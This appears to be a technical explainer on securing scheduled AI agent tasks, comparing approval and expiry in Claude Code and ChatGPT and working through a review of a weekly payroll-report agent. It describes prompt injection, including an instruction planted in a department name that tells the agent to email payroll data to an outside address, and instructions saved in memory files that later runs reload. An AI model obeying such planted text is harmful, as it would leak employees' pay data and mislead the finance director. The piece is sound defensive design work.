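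An agent shouldn't be able to edit whatever determines its future runs. According to Anthropic's *Desktop scheduled tasks*, the prompt for a local task is an ordinary file, and any change takes effect at the next run. A task needs approval each time it uses Anthropic's tool to change its prompt or schedule. The reviewer should also check whether the agent has permission to edit the file directly.

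Narrow credentials limit the damage when the model follows a planted instruction. In Managed Agents, Anthropic gives the agent a placeholder instead of a real access key. The system inserts the real key as a request leaves the agent's environment, and only if the request is going to a domain the developer has approved. The agent therefore can't reveal the key, but it can still misuse an approved service. For example, approving an email service's domain doesn't restrict who the agent can email.

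A scheduled task's default access can be much broader than the task needs. A new cloud task in Claude Code includes all the services the user has connected, and Claude can both read and write to them. Its messages and code changes appear under the user's name. The default limits on internet access don't apply to these services because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. A user who wants to block one has to remove it from the task.

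### Approval and expiry in current products

If a person approves each action just before it runs, the decision doesn't depend on an earlier review that may be out of date, provided the person can see the real recipient, content and amount. But approving actions takes time, and an owner who gets 48 requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are rare or hard to undo.

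| Product and type of job | Who decides on a risky action during a run | When the job ends |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, scheduled task | The user, if the action requires approval | When the user stops it or its end condition is met; inactive tasks may pause |
| Claude Code, cloud task | Usually a classifier, sometimes the user | One-time tasks turn off after running; recurring tasks continue |
| Claude Code, desktop task | The task's permission mode and saved approvals, otherwise the user | When the user pauses or deletes it, unless it was a one-time task |
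| Claude Code, in-session loop | The session's permissions; the built-in prompt also limits irreversible actions | After seven days at most |

OpenAI says that a scheduled task in ChatGPT may need the user's approval before it sends a message or changes outside data, and that the task then pauses until the user responds. Whether it needs approval depends partly on the permissions the user or workspace has set for the app.

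Claude Code's cloud tasks normally start in auto mode, in which a separate classifier model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need approval. Most runs may therefore finish without asking anyone, but a run stops and waits if an action matches a rule that requires asking a person or if the classifier has blocked too many actions. As with OpenClaw's "ok" status, a run marked successful may not have done its job, and a blocked network request appears only in the transcript.

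For desktop tasks, Anthropic suggests starting a test run and choosing "always allow" for the actions it needs, so that later runs skip most permission prompts. The user gives these approvals while the stored files are harmless, but the approvals still apply if a later run reads a planted instruction from those files. The user can review and revoke saved approvals on the task's page.

Anthropic's seven-day limit on in-session loops is a simple safeguard against forgotten loops, but a loop that runs every half hour can still run up to 336 times in that period. Expiry removes only the timer, so if the agent saved a planted instruction in a memory file, a new loop in the same project could load it again.

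### Reviewing a weekly payroll report

Suppose a company with 40 employees wants an agent to produce a payroll report every Friday at 4 p.m. The agent will read the week's figures, compare them with the previous week's and email a summary to the finance director. A reviewer examines the proposal on 9 October 2026.

| Item | As proposed | After the review | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
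| Prompt | A file in the agent's folder | The same text in a file the agent can't edit | Any change to the file |
| Wake-ups | The Friday timer and an unused web trigger | The timer only | A new trigger or a different schedule |
| Data | The whole payroll database | Hours, pay and department only | A new field or data source |
| Stored state | A free-form memory file | One row per week with the date, headcount and total pay | A new field, or a job that rewrites the rows |
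| Credentials | A full database account and the owner's mailbox | Read-only access to the three fields, and a mail tool with one fixed recipient | Wider access or a new recipient |
| Model and harness | Whatever the provider and developer supply | Named versions | A change to either |
| Approval | None | None for the normal report | A new kind of action |
| Expiry | None | 8 January 2027 | The expiry date |

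The original database includes employees' timesheet comments and bank details. The report needs neither, and any comment could contain an injected instruction, so the reviewer removes both.

The agent needs last week's total, but it doesn't need a memory file for that. After each run, the harness calculates the headcount and total from the database and saves them in columns that accept only numbers, so the columns can't store an instruction.

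The reviewer decides that the normal report doesn't need approval because it contains limited data and always goes to the finance director. Waiting for approval late on a Friday could delay it until Monday. If the agent also paid salaries, each batch of payments should need approval and protection against duplicate runs.

The harness can enforce many of these decisions before it calls the model. Let c contain the prompt, the schedule, the permissions, the recipient and the versions of the model and harness. The job runs only if

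$$h(c_{\text{now}})=h(c_{\text{approved}}),$$

where h is a hash function. If anything in c has changed, the harness stops the job and notifies the reviewer. This wouldn't detect a provider that replaced the model without changing its name.

The payroll figures can't be part of c because they should change every week. The harness can check them against limits instead. For example, it could hold the report for a person to review if the headcount is below 35 or above 45, or if total pay differs from the previous week's by more than 10%. These limits would sometimes stop a correct report, perhaps in a week when the company pays bonuses.

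Suppose somebody enters an injected instruction as a department name, telling the agent to send the report to an outside address. The reviewer removed the comments but kept the department names, so the model reads the instruction and may try to follow it. The mail tool doesn't let the agent choose the recipient, so any attempt fails. The agent has nowhere to save the instruction, but the department name stays in the database, and next Friday's run will read it again. The company should fix the entry and accept only names from a list. The attempt should trigger a new review even though no data left the company.

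The chance of harm from this route is

$$P(\text{text reaches the model})\times P(\text{model follows it}\mid\text{reached})\times P(\text{harness allows it}\mid\text{followed}).$$

The last factor is zero for an email to an outside address, whichever model the company uses, as long as the mail tool works as intended. It is close to one for a misleading sentence in the report, because the agent's job is to write sentences for the finance director. The harness should therefore print the pay figures straight from the database so the director can check the model's commentary against them.
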